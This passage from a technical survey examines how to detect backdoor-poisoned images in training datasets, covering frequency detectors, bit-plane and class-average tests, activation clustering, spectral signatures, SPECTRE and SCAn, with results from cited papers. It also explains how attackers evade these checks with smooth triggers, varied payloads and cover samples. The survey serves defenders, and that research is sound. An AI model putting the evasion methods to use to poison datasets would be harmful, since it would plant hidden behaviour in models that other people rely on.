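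Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well such a histogram test detects BppAttack. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared ten attacks on four datasets and found that BppAttack and WaNet change images very little. But all of the paper's image measures compare the triggered image with its clean original, which a defender doesn't have. An image can also be very close to its original and still have a histogram that no camera would produce.

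The same study suggests that a contributor using BppAttack would have to submit many such images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, poisoning 5% of the training set gave an attack success rate of 73.6%, but poisoning 0.3% gave only 1.02%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 99.8% with 5% poisoned to 69.5% with 2%.

### Looking for unnatural frequencies

The best-tested single-image detector looks for fine detail that photographs don't usually contain. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, applied the discrete cosine transform to whole images. In natural images, the transform's coefficients shrink quickly as the frequency rises, but many triggers disturb this pattern. A small patch has sharp edges, which contain energy at all frequencies. Blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Neural networks that generate triggers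 often leave fine, regular patterns when they enlarge their internal images.

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these disturbances without showing it any real trigger. They took clean images and made altered copies in five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle of random colour
- random noise
- a random shadow
- a faint copy of another image from the dataset

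They then transformed all the images and trained a network to separate clean ones from altered ones. Across eight kinds of trigger and three datasets, the detector found 98.5% of the triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on ordinary pixel values found only 1.38% of the images with a BadNets patch, compared with 90.50% for one trained on transformed images.

Small images again made detection harder. For face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a weighted sum of the coefficients could detect the triggers. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of model found only 28.41% of the BadNets images, and detecting all the triggers reliably required a network with six convolutional layers. A larger image has more high-frequency coefficients in which a trigger can show up.

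The 98.5% figure doesn't measure false alarms, which depend heavily on the data used to train the detector. Half of the images in each test were clean, so the false positive rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of triggered images found. GTSRB is the German traffic-sign collection used earlier, and TSRD is a Chinese one.

| Trained on | Tested on | Triggered images found | Clean images flagged |
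|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% to 100% | about 2% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6% to 100% | about 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2% to 99.99% | about 63% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned with 100 clean signs | GTSRB | 45.7% to 100% | about 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 86.4% to 100% | about 76% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned with 100 clean signs | TSRD | 84.0% to 99.9% | about 25% |

Without tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector was only about 68% accurate on GTSRB. It still caught nearly all the triggered images, but mostly because it flagged so many images overall, including nearly two thirds of the clean ones. Tuning it with 100 clean traffic-sign images and altered copies of them helped a lot, although detection of blended images on GTSRB fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. A defender therefore needs trusted images that resemble the suspect dataset. A mixture of cameras, image sizes and JPEG qualities could well cause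 the same trouble as a change of dataset, although these experiments didn't test that.

### An independent test on poisoned training sets

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tried the frequency detector on whole poisoned training sets, with poisoning rates kept as low as each attack allowed. After removing the flagged images, the experimenters trained a new model on the rest. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

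| Attack | Poisoned images found | Attack success before removal | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label patch) | 100% | 99.8% | 1.5% |
| Blending | 90.7% | 93.5% | 33.7% |
| ISSBA | 80.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Adap-Patch | 65.3% | 100% | 98.5% |
| SIG | 41.0% | 80.2% | 67.3% |
| WaNet | 6.1% | 93.9% | 86.3% |

The Adap-Patch attack also adds *cover samples*, images that contain the trigger but keep their true labels. The detector did well against patches and, somewhat surprisingly, against ISSBA. It did badly against the smooth SIG wave and failed against WaNet, where it flagged a larger share of the clean images (10.8%) than of the poisoned ones. The WaNet result fits how the detector works, since shifting a picture slightly adds little fine detail.

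The share of poisoned images found does not reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. The ISSBA backdoor almost disappeared even though about a fifth of its images were missed, while the blended attack still worked a third of the time with less than a tenth missed.

False alarms were rare on CIFAR-10, at about 0.8% in most tests. But on GTSRB, the detector flagged about 34% of clean signs, even when the dataset contained no poisoned images. This is nearly three times the rate implied by Zeng and colleagues' own GTSRB results. Defenders shouldn't rely on a published false positive rate without measuring it again on trusted images from the dataset they are checking.

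Tests on triggered inputs can also make detection look easier than it is. Tajalli and colleagues point out that some attacks, including Narcissus, use a fainter trigger in the training images than in the images that later activate the backdoor. An auditor of training data sees only the fainter trigger.

### Triggers designed to look smooth

Zeng and colleagues also showed how to evade their own detector. Their attack uses a trained classifier to compute a change that pushes images towards another class, then removes the fine detail from that change with a low-pass filter. Repeating these steps builds up a single smooth pattern to use as the trigger. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time. Triggers made by filtering ordinary patches and pictures succeeded 75.54% of the time on average.

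On GTSRB, the original detector found only 55.31% of the images with the smooth trigger. Retraining it with examples of that trigger raised the figure to 85.53%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector also found 89.37% of images with other filtered triggers it hadn't seen. Retraining with a simple filtered patch hadn't generalised this way, so the defender needs strong examples to learn from. The defender in this experiment had the attacker's own trigger, which a real auditor can't expect to have.

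Later attacks are designed to be smooth. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* searches only about the lowest 18% of the spectrum and changes three frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.88% of the time with 5% of the training set poisoned, and its image-quality score implies a typical change of only about 1.5 steps. The paper concludes that frequency inspection is ineffective against the attack, but its evidence is a visual comparison of average spectra. This is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate, because a trained detector can respond to differences that are hard to see in a plot.

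In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the detector to improve an attack on networks that locate objects in pictures. They trained a classifier on the same kinds of synthetic alterations that Zeng and colleagues used, then used its outputs and a smoothing filter to train a trigger generator to avoid high-frequency traces.

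## What shows up only when many images are compared?

A network can learn a trigger only if the trigger recurs, so a defender who has the whole training set can search for the repetition. Li and colleagues call their LSB trigger image-agnostic, meaning the same payload goes into every poisoned image, whatever the image shows.

Steganalysts have long known that more images give more evidence. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker argued that a single image rarely contains enough evidence for very reliable detection, such as one false alarm in 100,000, and studied ways to combine results from many images. The simplest is to run a payload estimator on every image and count the estimates above zero, which will be about half of them in a clean set.

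If 50 of the 5,000 images in a class carry a full payload, the count rises by only 0.7 standard deviations by Ker's formula. A threshold that catches half of such attacks would also flag about a quarter of clean classes. This is the method's worst case, and Ker's other methods use more of the information in each estimate. But all of these methods test each image separately and then combine the results. Comparing the images' bits directly is much more powerful when the payload is always the same.

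### Comparing pairs of images

The lowest bit plane of a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 bits. Suppose these bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin in clean images. The number of matching bits between two clean planes of N bits then averages N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2. Here the average is 1,536 and the standard deviation is about 28.

Two images with the same payload across the whole plane agree in all 3,072 places, which is 55 standard deviations above the average. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, and the best-matching clean pair should agree in roughly 1,700 places. A threshold of 1,730 would therefore produce almost no false alarms, and two poisoned images would be enough to reveal the attack.

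The two tricks that defeat single-image tests don't help the attacker when many images are compared. Encrypting the text makes its bits look random, but they are still the same in every image. Changing a pixel value by one, instead of overwriting its last bit, still leaves the payload in that bit.

A payload that covers a share c of the N places raises the agreement by cN/2, or c√N standard deviations. The agreement would pass the threshold once the payload covered about an eighth of the plane. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the 4,000 bits of the "Apple" payload cover less than 3% of the lowest plane, but they would still raise the agreement by about ten standard deviations.

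The payload in *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* sits in a block that changes position, so it usually wouldn't line up between two images. The defender can slide one image's bit plane over the other's and record the best match. At the right shift, the block's 768 values produce 384 more agreements than chance would, a difference of at least 14 standard deviations. Trying about 1,000 shifts per pair takes much more computing, but it raises the detection threshold only to about eight standard deviations.

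### Averaging each bit over a class

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so checking every pair becomes slow for very large datasets. Averaging needs only one pass through each class:

1. For each place j, find mⱼ, the share of the class's n images that have a 1 there.
2. Convert it to zⱼ = 2√n (mⱼ − ½), which measures its distance from one half in standard deviations.
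3. Add up the squares to get Q = Σ zⱼ².

In a clean class, Q averages N with a standard deviation of √(2N), or 3,072 and 78 here. If a share p of the class carries the payload, the average bit moves to ½ + p/2 where the payload has a 1, and to ½ − p/2 where it has a 0. Each zⱼ therefore moves by p√n, and Q rises by about Nnp². Dividing by √(2N) gives the rise in standard deviations:

n p² √(N/2)

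The defender can also use the averages to guess the payload, by taking the more common bit at each place, and then compare every image with that guess. A clean image should agree with it in about 1,550 places, which is slightly more than half because the image itself contributed to the averages.

| Images with payload | Share of class | Rise in Q, standard deviations | Payload bits guessed correctly | Places where a poisoned image matches the guess |
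|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 5,000 | 0.4% | 3 | 61% | 1,880 |
| 50 of 5,000 | 1% | 20 | 76% | 2,340 |
| 200 of 5,200 | 3.8% | 300 | 99.8% | 3,065 |
| 500 of 5,500 | 9.1% | 1,780 | 100% | 3,072 |

The third row has the same number of relabelled images as the "Apple" attack on CIFAR-10. A defender could read the word directly from the class average.

In the first row, Q rises by three standard deviations, which is weak evidence when there are many classes to check. The rise is small because Q in effect adds up the agreement of every pair in the class, and only 190 of about 12.5 million pairs share the payload. But even a guess that gets only 61% of the bits right puts each poisoned image about 12 standard deviations above the clean ones, so the second comparison is worth making even if Q looks normal.

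### The closest published tests

Nobody appears to have run these bit tests on a poisoned training set. The closest experiments come from forensic steganalysts, who try to locate hidden messages when many images carry them in the same pixels. Pibre and colleagues describe two methods, one by Ker and one by Quach. Both estimate what each image looked like before the message was hidden, subtract the estimate, and accumulate what remains, called the *residual*, at each pixel. Quach's method located more than 90% of a 0.5-bit-per-pixel payload, using between 100 and 10,000 images depending on how the data was hidden.

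Locating the payload pixels is much easier when the original images are known. Quach (2013), in *Steganography and Steganalysis in Digital Media*, gives the number of image pairs needed for simple LSB replacement as log₂ m. If m is the number of payload pixels, a payload of 3,072 bits would need only about 12 pairs, because each payload pixel changes in about half of them. *Extracting hidden messages in steganographic images* shows that average residuals can also reveal the order of the message bits if the images carry payloads of different lengths.

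Ker and Lubenko (2009), in *Feature reduction and payload location with WAM steganalysis*, extended payload location to methods that hide data by raising or lowering pixel values by one. They note that a sender can easily evade this technique, since it works only when someone reuses a key by mistake.

The method most similar to the pairwise test is Quach's, in *Separating Steganographic Images by Embedding Key*. It determines whether two altered images share a key and groups a collection by key, without the originals, provided the payloads aren't too large. But it starts with images known to contain hidden data, and most of a defender's images are clean.

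### Patterns added to the pixel values

The bit tests miss triggers that add a fixed amount to each pixel. If a value is equally likely to be odd or even, adding 7 doesn't change that. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard normally leaves the lowest bit unchanged, because adding or subtracting 10 doesn't affect whether a number is odd or even.

When a trigger adds the same pattern to every poisoned image, the defender can look for it by averaging the pixel values of each class. If a share p of a class contains a pattern of strength A, the class average contains it at strength pA. Barni and colleagues added a brightness ramp of up to 30 steps to handwritten digits, which have a nearly uniform dark background. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the right edge of that class's average would rise from almost 0 to 6, while the other nine averages would stay near 0 there, so comparing the ten would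 make the ramp obvious.

The 20-step wave on traffic signs would shrink to 4 steps in the class average, where it would be mixed with the edges of the signs. The defender can separate the two by measuring how strongly each image contains a wave of a given frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the six-cycle wave varies by about 5 steps between clean signs. Its average over 1,000 signs would then vary by only 0.16 steps, and the trigger's 4 steps would be 25 times as large. Signs in one class also share edges, so the average isn't exactly zero even without a trigger, and the defender should compare it with the averages for classes of similar signs.

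For fine patterns, it is better to average residuals, here meaning each pixel minus the average of its neighbours. If the pattern has strength A in the residuals and the leftover picture detail has a typical size σ, the rise in the summed score becomes

n p² (A/σ)² √(N/2)

If A and σ are equal, this is the same as for an LSB payload, so a checkerboard in 20 of 5,000 images would raise the score by only about three standard deviations. Taking residuals also removes most of a slow ramp, so no single kind of average works for every trigger.

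Zeng and colleagues published average spectra for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 face photographs, and the averages for triggered images had clear excesses at high frequencies. Those averages included no clean images, so in a class with 1% of its images poisoned, the excess in its average spectrum would be a hundredth as large.

The same problem affects research on watermarks, which owners hide in images to show where the images came from. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) averaged marked images and subtracted an average of unrelated clean ones. This revealed fixed marks, including barcode-like lines and ripples. Just over 100 images were enough to remove most marks with little visible damage. If only 1% of the images were marked, the pattern in the average would be a hundredth as strong, and recovering it as clearly would take 10,000 times as many images,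 or about a million.

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) studied images whose owners had altered them to make them useless for training. When every image in a class had the same added pattern, a simple linear model trained on the raw pixels could recover enough of the pattern to remove it. This supports comparing classes to find backdoors, but a backdoor attacker usually alters only a small fraction of the images in a class.

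The ten image measures used by Tajalli and colleagues don't capture repetition across images, so a trigger could score well on all ten and still be visible in the average of a class's images.

### Innocent reasons for a shared pattern

The low bits of real images aren't always fair or independent. An overexposed sky has the value 255, whose last bit is 1, and a black border has the value 0. If the same fifth of two clean images is saturated, their expected agreement rises by about 307 places, or 11 standard deviations. Almost any two images of handwritten digits would match because their backgrounds are black. The defender should leave out values of 0 and 255 and recalculate N for the places that remain.

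A greyscale photograph saved as a colour image has the same bits in all three channels. This raises the standard deviation from 28 to 48 when two such images are compared, but a full payload would still stand out.

Identical low bits are far more suspicious in two different pictures than in duplicate photographs, which match in both their low and high bits even without a payload.

A shared camera or file format is harder to rule out. Sensors leave faint patterns, and JPEG compression works on a fixed grid of blocks. Pibre and colleagues found that a rich-model steganalyser had an error of 24.67% on photographs from familiar cameras and 48.29% on photographs from unfamiliar ones, which is almost the same as guessing. A class that came mostly from one website could therefore differ from the others without being poisoned.

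Legitimate watermarks may become the most common cause of false alarms. According to *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking* (Dong, Li and Wang, 2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have all added watermarking to their generative AI products. If one class contains many AI-generated images, they may share a hidden pattern that nobody meant as a trigger. A network might still learn to associate that pattern with the class, so the finding would be worth investigating.

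### Setting the threshold by shuffling labels

These complications make it unwise to take a threshold straight from the coin-toss model. Ker found that even standard LSB estimators can produce extreme errors so often that their variance may be infinite, in which case a bell curve would badly underestimate false alarms. A permutation test gets its threshold from the dataset itself:

1. Compute the score for every class and record the highest.
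2. Shuffle the labels among all the images, keeping the class sizes the same, and record the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times. If the real score is higher than all 999, the chance of such a result is at most 1 in 1,000 if the labels have nothing to do with the pattern.

If 50 poisoned images are all in one CIFAR-10 class, shuffling spreads them over ten classes, about five to each. This reduces the rise in Q from 20 standard deviations to about 0.2. A pattern from a codec used for the whole dataset remains after every shuffle, so it doesn't cause an alarm.

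For the same reason, the test would miss a trigger spread evenly over all classes, and it would be less sensitive if other classes contained cover samples. Comparing pairs of images across the whole dataset avoids this weakness.

Shuffling the labels also can't show why a class is different. Almost every class would fail the test on ordinary pixel averages, because many subjects tend to have typical backgrounds, such as blue water for ships. Low bits and residuals are more suitable. If the defender knows where each image came from, shuffling labels only among images from the same source removes many innocent causes.

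### When the pattern differs from image to image

An attacker can weaken the averages by using several payloads. With k unrelated payloads in equal shares, the rise in Q is 1/k as large. Yang, Ci and colleagues saw a similar effect with watermarks. Subtracting the averaged pattern reduced a watermark detector's score to below 0.2, where 1 is perfect, but mixing three marks raised it above 0.7. The pairwise test would still work if at least two images shared each payload.

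Noise written by a neural network, as in ISSBA, is a harder case. Dong and colleagues measured how much of such noise is common to all images. They subtracted the originals from 100 watermarked images, averaged the residuals, added the average to unrelated images, and checked whether the decoder could read the message from them. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1, three systems scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08. So one neural encoder may add nearly the same pattern to every image while another adapts it to each.

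It isn't clear where ISSBA falls in this range. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) found that residuals cluster clearly when they carry the same user's secret, and demonstrated a forgery against StegaStamp based on averaged residuals. ISSBA takes its encoder settings from StegaStamp, so these results suggest that ISSBA's noise has a shared component. However, Yang, Ci and colleagues class StegaStamp among the methods that adapt to the image, and the adaptive methods they tested, which did not include StegaStamp, largely resisted averaging.

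An attacker could also train an encoder to avoid adding the same pattern to different images. *ResGuard* (2026) does this to protect watermarks from anyone who has both the original and marked versions of some images and could use the difference between them, called the residual, to remove the mark from others. It measures the cosine similarity between residuals that carry the same message in different images, which is 1 when two residuals have the same shape. Its training reduced this similarity by 0.816 for the watermarking system CIN, but only by 0.178 for HiDDeN.

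Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours according to a fixed rule. All images in a class share the same rule, but the noise pattern differs in each one. A linear model given only the noise identified the class 39.58% of the time, compared with 100% or nearly so for the other kinds of noise tested. Neural networks still learned the autoregressive noise, and did badly on clean images as a result.

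To find a shared rule, the defender has to average something that the rule keeps constant. BppAttack changes different pixels in each image but always limits pixel values to the same 32 levels. If 1% of a class's images are poisoned and pixel values are otherwise evenly spread, the class's combined histogram would have about 7% more pixels at each of those levels than a clean one. Regular spikes about eight pixel values apart would be hard to explain by chance. WaNet's warping leaves no comparably simple trace in the pixel values.

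## Do a trained network's internal features give poisoned images away?

Even if a trigger such as WaNet's warp is hard to find in the pixel values, a network trained on the poisoned images learns to recognise it. A defender can therefore let a network find the trigger and then examine what the network has learned. Most detectors of this kind follow the same procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset as it is, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
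2. Run every training image through the classifier and record its *features*, the numbers that an inner layer computes for it.
3. Sort the images by label.
4. Within each label, look for a second group whose features set it apart from the rest.

After a dirty-label attack, the images labelled "bird" might include 5,000 birds and 500 trucks with a trigger. The network classifies them all as birds, but it relies on wings and beaks for the real birds and on the trigger for the trucks, so its internal features should differ between the two groups.

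A trigger that is faint in the pixels can be prominent in the features because training strengthens whatever helps predict the label. Changing pixel values by a few steps is tiny next to the differences between photographs, but if that change predicts "bird" almost perfectly, training increases the weights that respond to it. By the later layers, its effect can be larger than the difference between one bird and another.

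Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, showed that a trigger can determine the predicted class almost regardless of the rest of the image. They pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and traffic-sign networks with a backdoor assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, even when all the poisoned training images had come from a single class of sign.

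### Splitting each class into two clusters

The simplest way to look for a second group is to split every class in two and see whether the split makes sense. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the features from the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. They then apply 2-means clustering, which starts with two provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until the groups stop changing.

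On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's internal features separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was only 58.6% accurate, worse than calling every image clean. This is good evidence that the network amplifies the trigger, although the trigger in this test was a visible pattern in the corner.

Clustering always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether either of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

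- **Size.** A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. A score near 0 means that the clusters run into each other, and a score near 1 means that they are far apart.
- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images in that cluster. If it gives them some other label more often than their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

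The table gives the first two measures for some of the classes, before and after poisoning. The attacks poisoned 30% of the warning signs and 15% of every other class.

| Class | Smaller cluster, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 47% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit 2 | 43% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Digit 4 | 30% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
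| Speed-limit signs | 37% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 45% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Neither measure is reliable on its own. The silhouette score of the warning signs didn't change, and their smaller cluster was about as large as that of the clean 4s. Reclassification worked in every case, and Chen and colleagues recommend it, but it requires another round of training for each suspect cluster. It also assumes that poisoned images are mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the excluded images labeled as birds are birds, so a new network would probably classify them as birds too, and the check would clear them.

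Activation clustering needs no clean reference set and no estimate of the poisoning rate. Its weakness is small groups. 2-means favours the split that most reduces the squared distances between images and their cluster's centre. If the clean features follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in their widest direction, cutting that curve down the middle lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64σ². Splitting off a poisoned share p at a distance D lowers it by p(1 − p)D². The poisoned images therefore get their own cluster only if D is greater than about

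0.8σ / √(p(1 − p))

That is 2.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 8σ when 1% is. Chen and colleagues never poisoned less than 10% of the target class, and on traffic signs they couldn't plant a backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of it.

Larger groups can also be hard to separate if the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of CIFAR-10 images poisoned by altering a single pixel, whose features overlap with those of clean images.

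### Scoring images along one direction

Instead of sorting images into clusters, the defender can give each one a score. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score the images in a class as follows:

1. Subtract the class's average features from those of each image.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one row of centred features per image.
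3. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction, ((h − h̄) · v)², where h is the image's features and h̄ the class average.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned, and train again.

In an example class of five images with two features each, the average feature vector is (2.8, 2.6), and the features vary most along the direction v = (0.8, 0.6).

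| Image | Features | Minus the average | Position along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−1.8, −0.6) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Clean | (3, 2) | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (−0.8, −1.6) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Clean | (2, 3) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Poisoned | (6, 5) | (3.2, 2.4) | 4.0 | 16.00 |

The clean images vary equally in both directions around their average of (2, 2). The poisoned image stretches the class along the line from (2, 2) to (6, 5), which has the direction (0.8, 0.6). The method finds the trigger's direction without any information about which image is poisoned.

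This works only if the poisoned images stretch the class more than its natural variation does. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and Δ the difference between the average clean and average poisoned features. The poisoned images then add a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. Tran and colleagues show that the two groups are separable along v if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, ‖Δ‖² is 25, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the right side is 15 and the condition holds. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and at 1% they have to be 24.5 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no attempt to find the smallest constant that would do. Still, a careful attacker who poisons few images is harder to catch with this method, as with clustering.

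Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers shaped like a pixel, an X or an L. When they added 500 relabelled images to a class of 5,000, at most seven remained after the deletion. With 250, up to 57 remained, but retraining still removed the backdoor. Adding poisoned cars to the "cat" class raised its largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but its second-largest only from 892 to 1,031. When they ran the method on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

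Tran and colleagues tested whether a class containing several kinds of object would hide the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, and the method still left no more than six poisoned images in any run.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. With a limit of 10%, the method deletes 15% of the images in every class, including the nine clean ones. It remains in use; *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, uses it to pick out suspect images.

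The method's central assumption can fail completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack whose training images don't show the trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the method flagged 135. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the experimenters had told the algorithm which class to search. In the best case, it found almost half of the poisoned images.

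*Just Rotate it* (2022) used image rotation as the trigger and found that clean and poisoned features separated in some training runs but not in others, depending on the network's random starting weights. A defender who finds nothing in one trained network should probably train a second before concluding that the data are clean.

### Whitening the features first

The direction in which a class varies the most is often unrelated to the trigger. Pictures of birds, for example, may differ greatly in how much sky surrounds the bird, and that variation can hide a smaller shift caused by the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by *whitening*, which rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction.

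Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 10 on one feature and 1 on another. The poisoned 5% of the class look the same on the first feature but are shifted by 5 on the second. The shift adds about 1.2 to the second feature's variance.

| Rescaling | Variance of feature 1 | Variance of feature 2 | Direction the method picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.2 | Feature 1 (wrong) |
| By the spread of all images | 1 | 1 | Neither stands out |
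| By the spread of clean images | 1 | 2.2 | Feature 2 (right) |

Ordinary whitening fails because it estimates the spread from data that includes the poisoned images, so the rescaling cancels the excess spread that would expose them. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that in cases like this, filtering can fail to reduce the poisoned share if it uses no whitening or ordinary whitening. Without whitening, the poisoned images may sit near the centre along the chosen direction, so the filter deletes clean images and raises the poisoned share of the class.

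The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE uses a *robust* estimator of the mean and covariance, which limits how far a small group of outliers can pull the result. The whole method has three steps:

1. Project the features onto their top k directions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features but only 5,000 images per class, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix robustly.
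2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance, and use them to whiten the features.
3. Score each image and delete the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.

The score in the third step is a compromise. An image's position along the top direction is a good guide if there is one trigger pointing in one direction, and its overall distance from the centre is better if the evidence is spread over several. Hayase and colleagues use

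τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where h̃ is an image's whitened features, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened features, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal of Q. At α = 0 the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared position along the top direction. They set α to 4. In a test with about 500 poisoned images, this left none in the class, whereas using only the top direction left 118.

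The ablation shows how much robust whitening contributes, using the same score for all three versions in the table. The sine wave is a weak form of the SIG trigger, with a strength of 6 steps.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Found without whitening | Found with ordinary whitening | Found with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
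| Sine wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Sine wave | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Label-consistent patch | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

The sine-wave results are the most relevant to hidden triggers. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time after cleaning with spectral signatures, but only 0.4% of the time after cleaning with SPECTRE.

Hayase and colleagues also found spectral signatures less effective against single-pixel triggers than Tran and colleagues had. With 125 poisoned images in the training set, deleting the highest-scoring images raised the attack success rate from 62.7% to 83.4%, because most of the deleted images were clean. The results may differ because the two teams used different pairs of classes and several of Tran and colleagues' triggers were larger shapes.

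SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, but not a clean reference set. It also depends heavily on k. One attack with 31 poisoned images required a k of at least 85, while another with 500 required a k of at most 55. Hayase and colleagues automatically choose the k that gives the highest average score after a trial cleaning. With this method, SPECTRE found 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With k fixed at 20, it would have found none in the worst case.

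They identify the target class the same way, by taking the class with the highest average score. This choice was correct in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. But some class always has the highest score, so without a threshold the method would flag a class even in a clean dataset.

### Testing for one group or two

All of these methods examine one class at a time. Tang and colleagues compare classes instead, because they had found an attack that makes a poisoned class look normal on its own. The attack, TaCT, adds the trigger to images from one source class, such as stop signs, and relabels them as the target class. It also adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network therefore learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears with a stop sign. A poisoned image's features then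 depend on the sign as well as the trigger, and they mix with the features of the target class.

Their detector, SCAn, assumes that an image's features are the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

The first part, μ, is the *identity* of the class, and the second, e, is variation such as pose or lighting. SCAn also assumes that this variation follows the same bell curve in every class, so that a smile, for example, changes one face in much the same way as another. Under this model, a clean class has one identity and a poisoned class has two.

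SCAn first estimates the covariance S of the variation from a clean reference set. For each class, it then splits the images into two groups at random, computes both groups' centres, reassigns each image to the group it fits better given S, and repeats until the groups settle. It measures how much better two centres describe the class than one:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

Here μ is the centre of the whole class and μⱼ is the centre of the image's group. Two centres always fit better than one, so the raw value of J means little. SCAn instead compares J across classes using the median and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the typical distance from the median. It flags a class whose J is more than about 7.4 scaled MADs from the median.

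When set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes in TaCT attacks on traffic signs, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes, and activation clustering flagged 77.5%. Against ordinary attacks, neither method flagged any clean classes at that setting. SCAn's clean reference set could be as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the reference set was poisoned.

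However, how much splitting off a group improves J depends on the group's size as well as its distance, so SCAn has the same trouble with small groups as 2-means. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 images with the trigger before it can reliably recognise more of them. An attacker can also aim different triggers at many classes, which raises the median and the MAD. With a reference set of 1% of the traffic-sign data, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight or more triggers.

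The assumption of shared variation suits faces and traffic signs better than everyday photographs, where ships may vary in different ways from frogs. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also dispute the assumption that features are normally distributed, since about 60% of the features they tested failed a standard check for normality.

### Correlations between features

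Ma and colleagues focused on triggers that differ from image to image, which Abbasi and colleagues also identify as a weakness of older dataset-cleaning methods. A varying trigger may not shift the average features in a consistent direction, but it can still change which features occur together.

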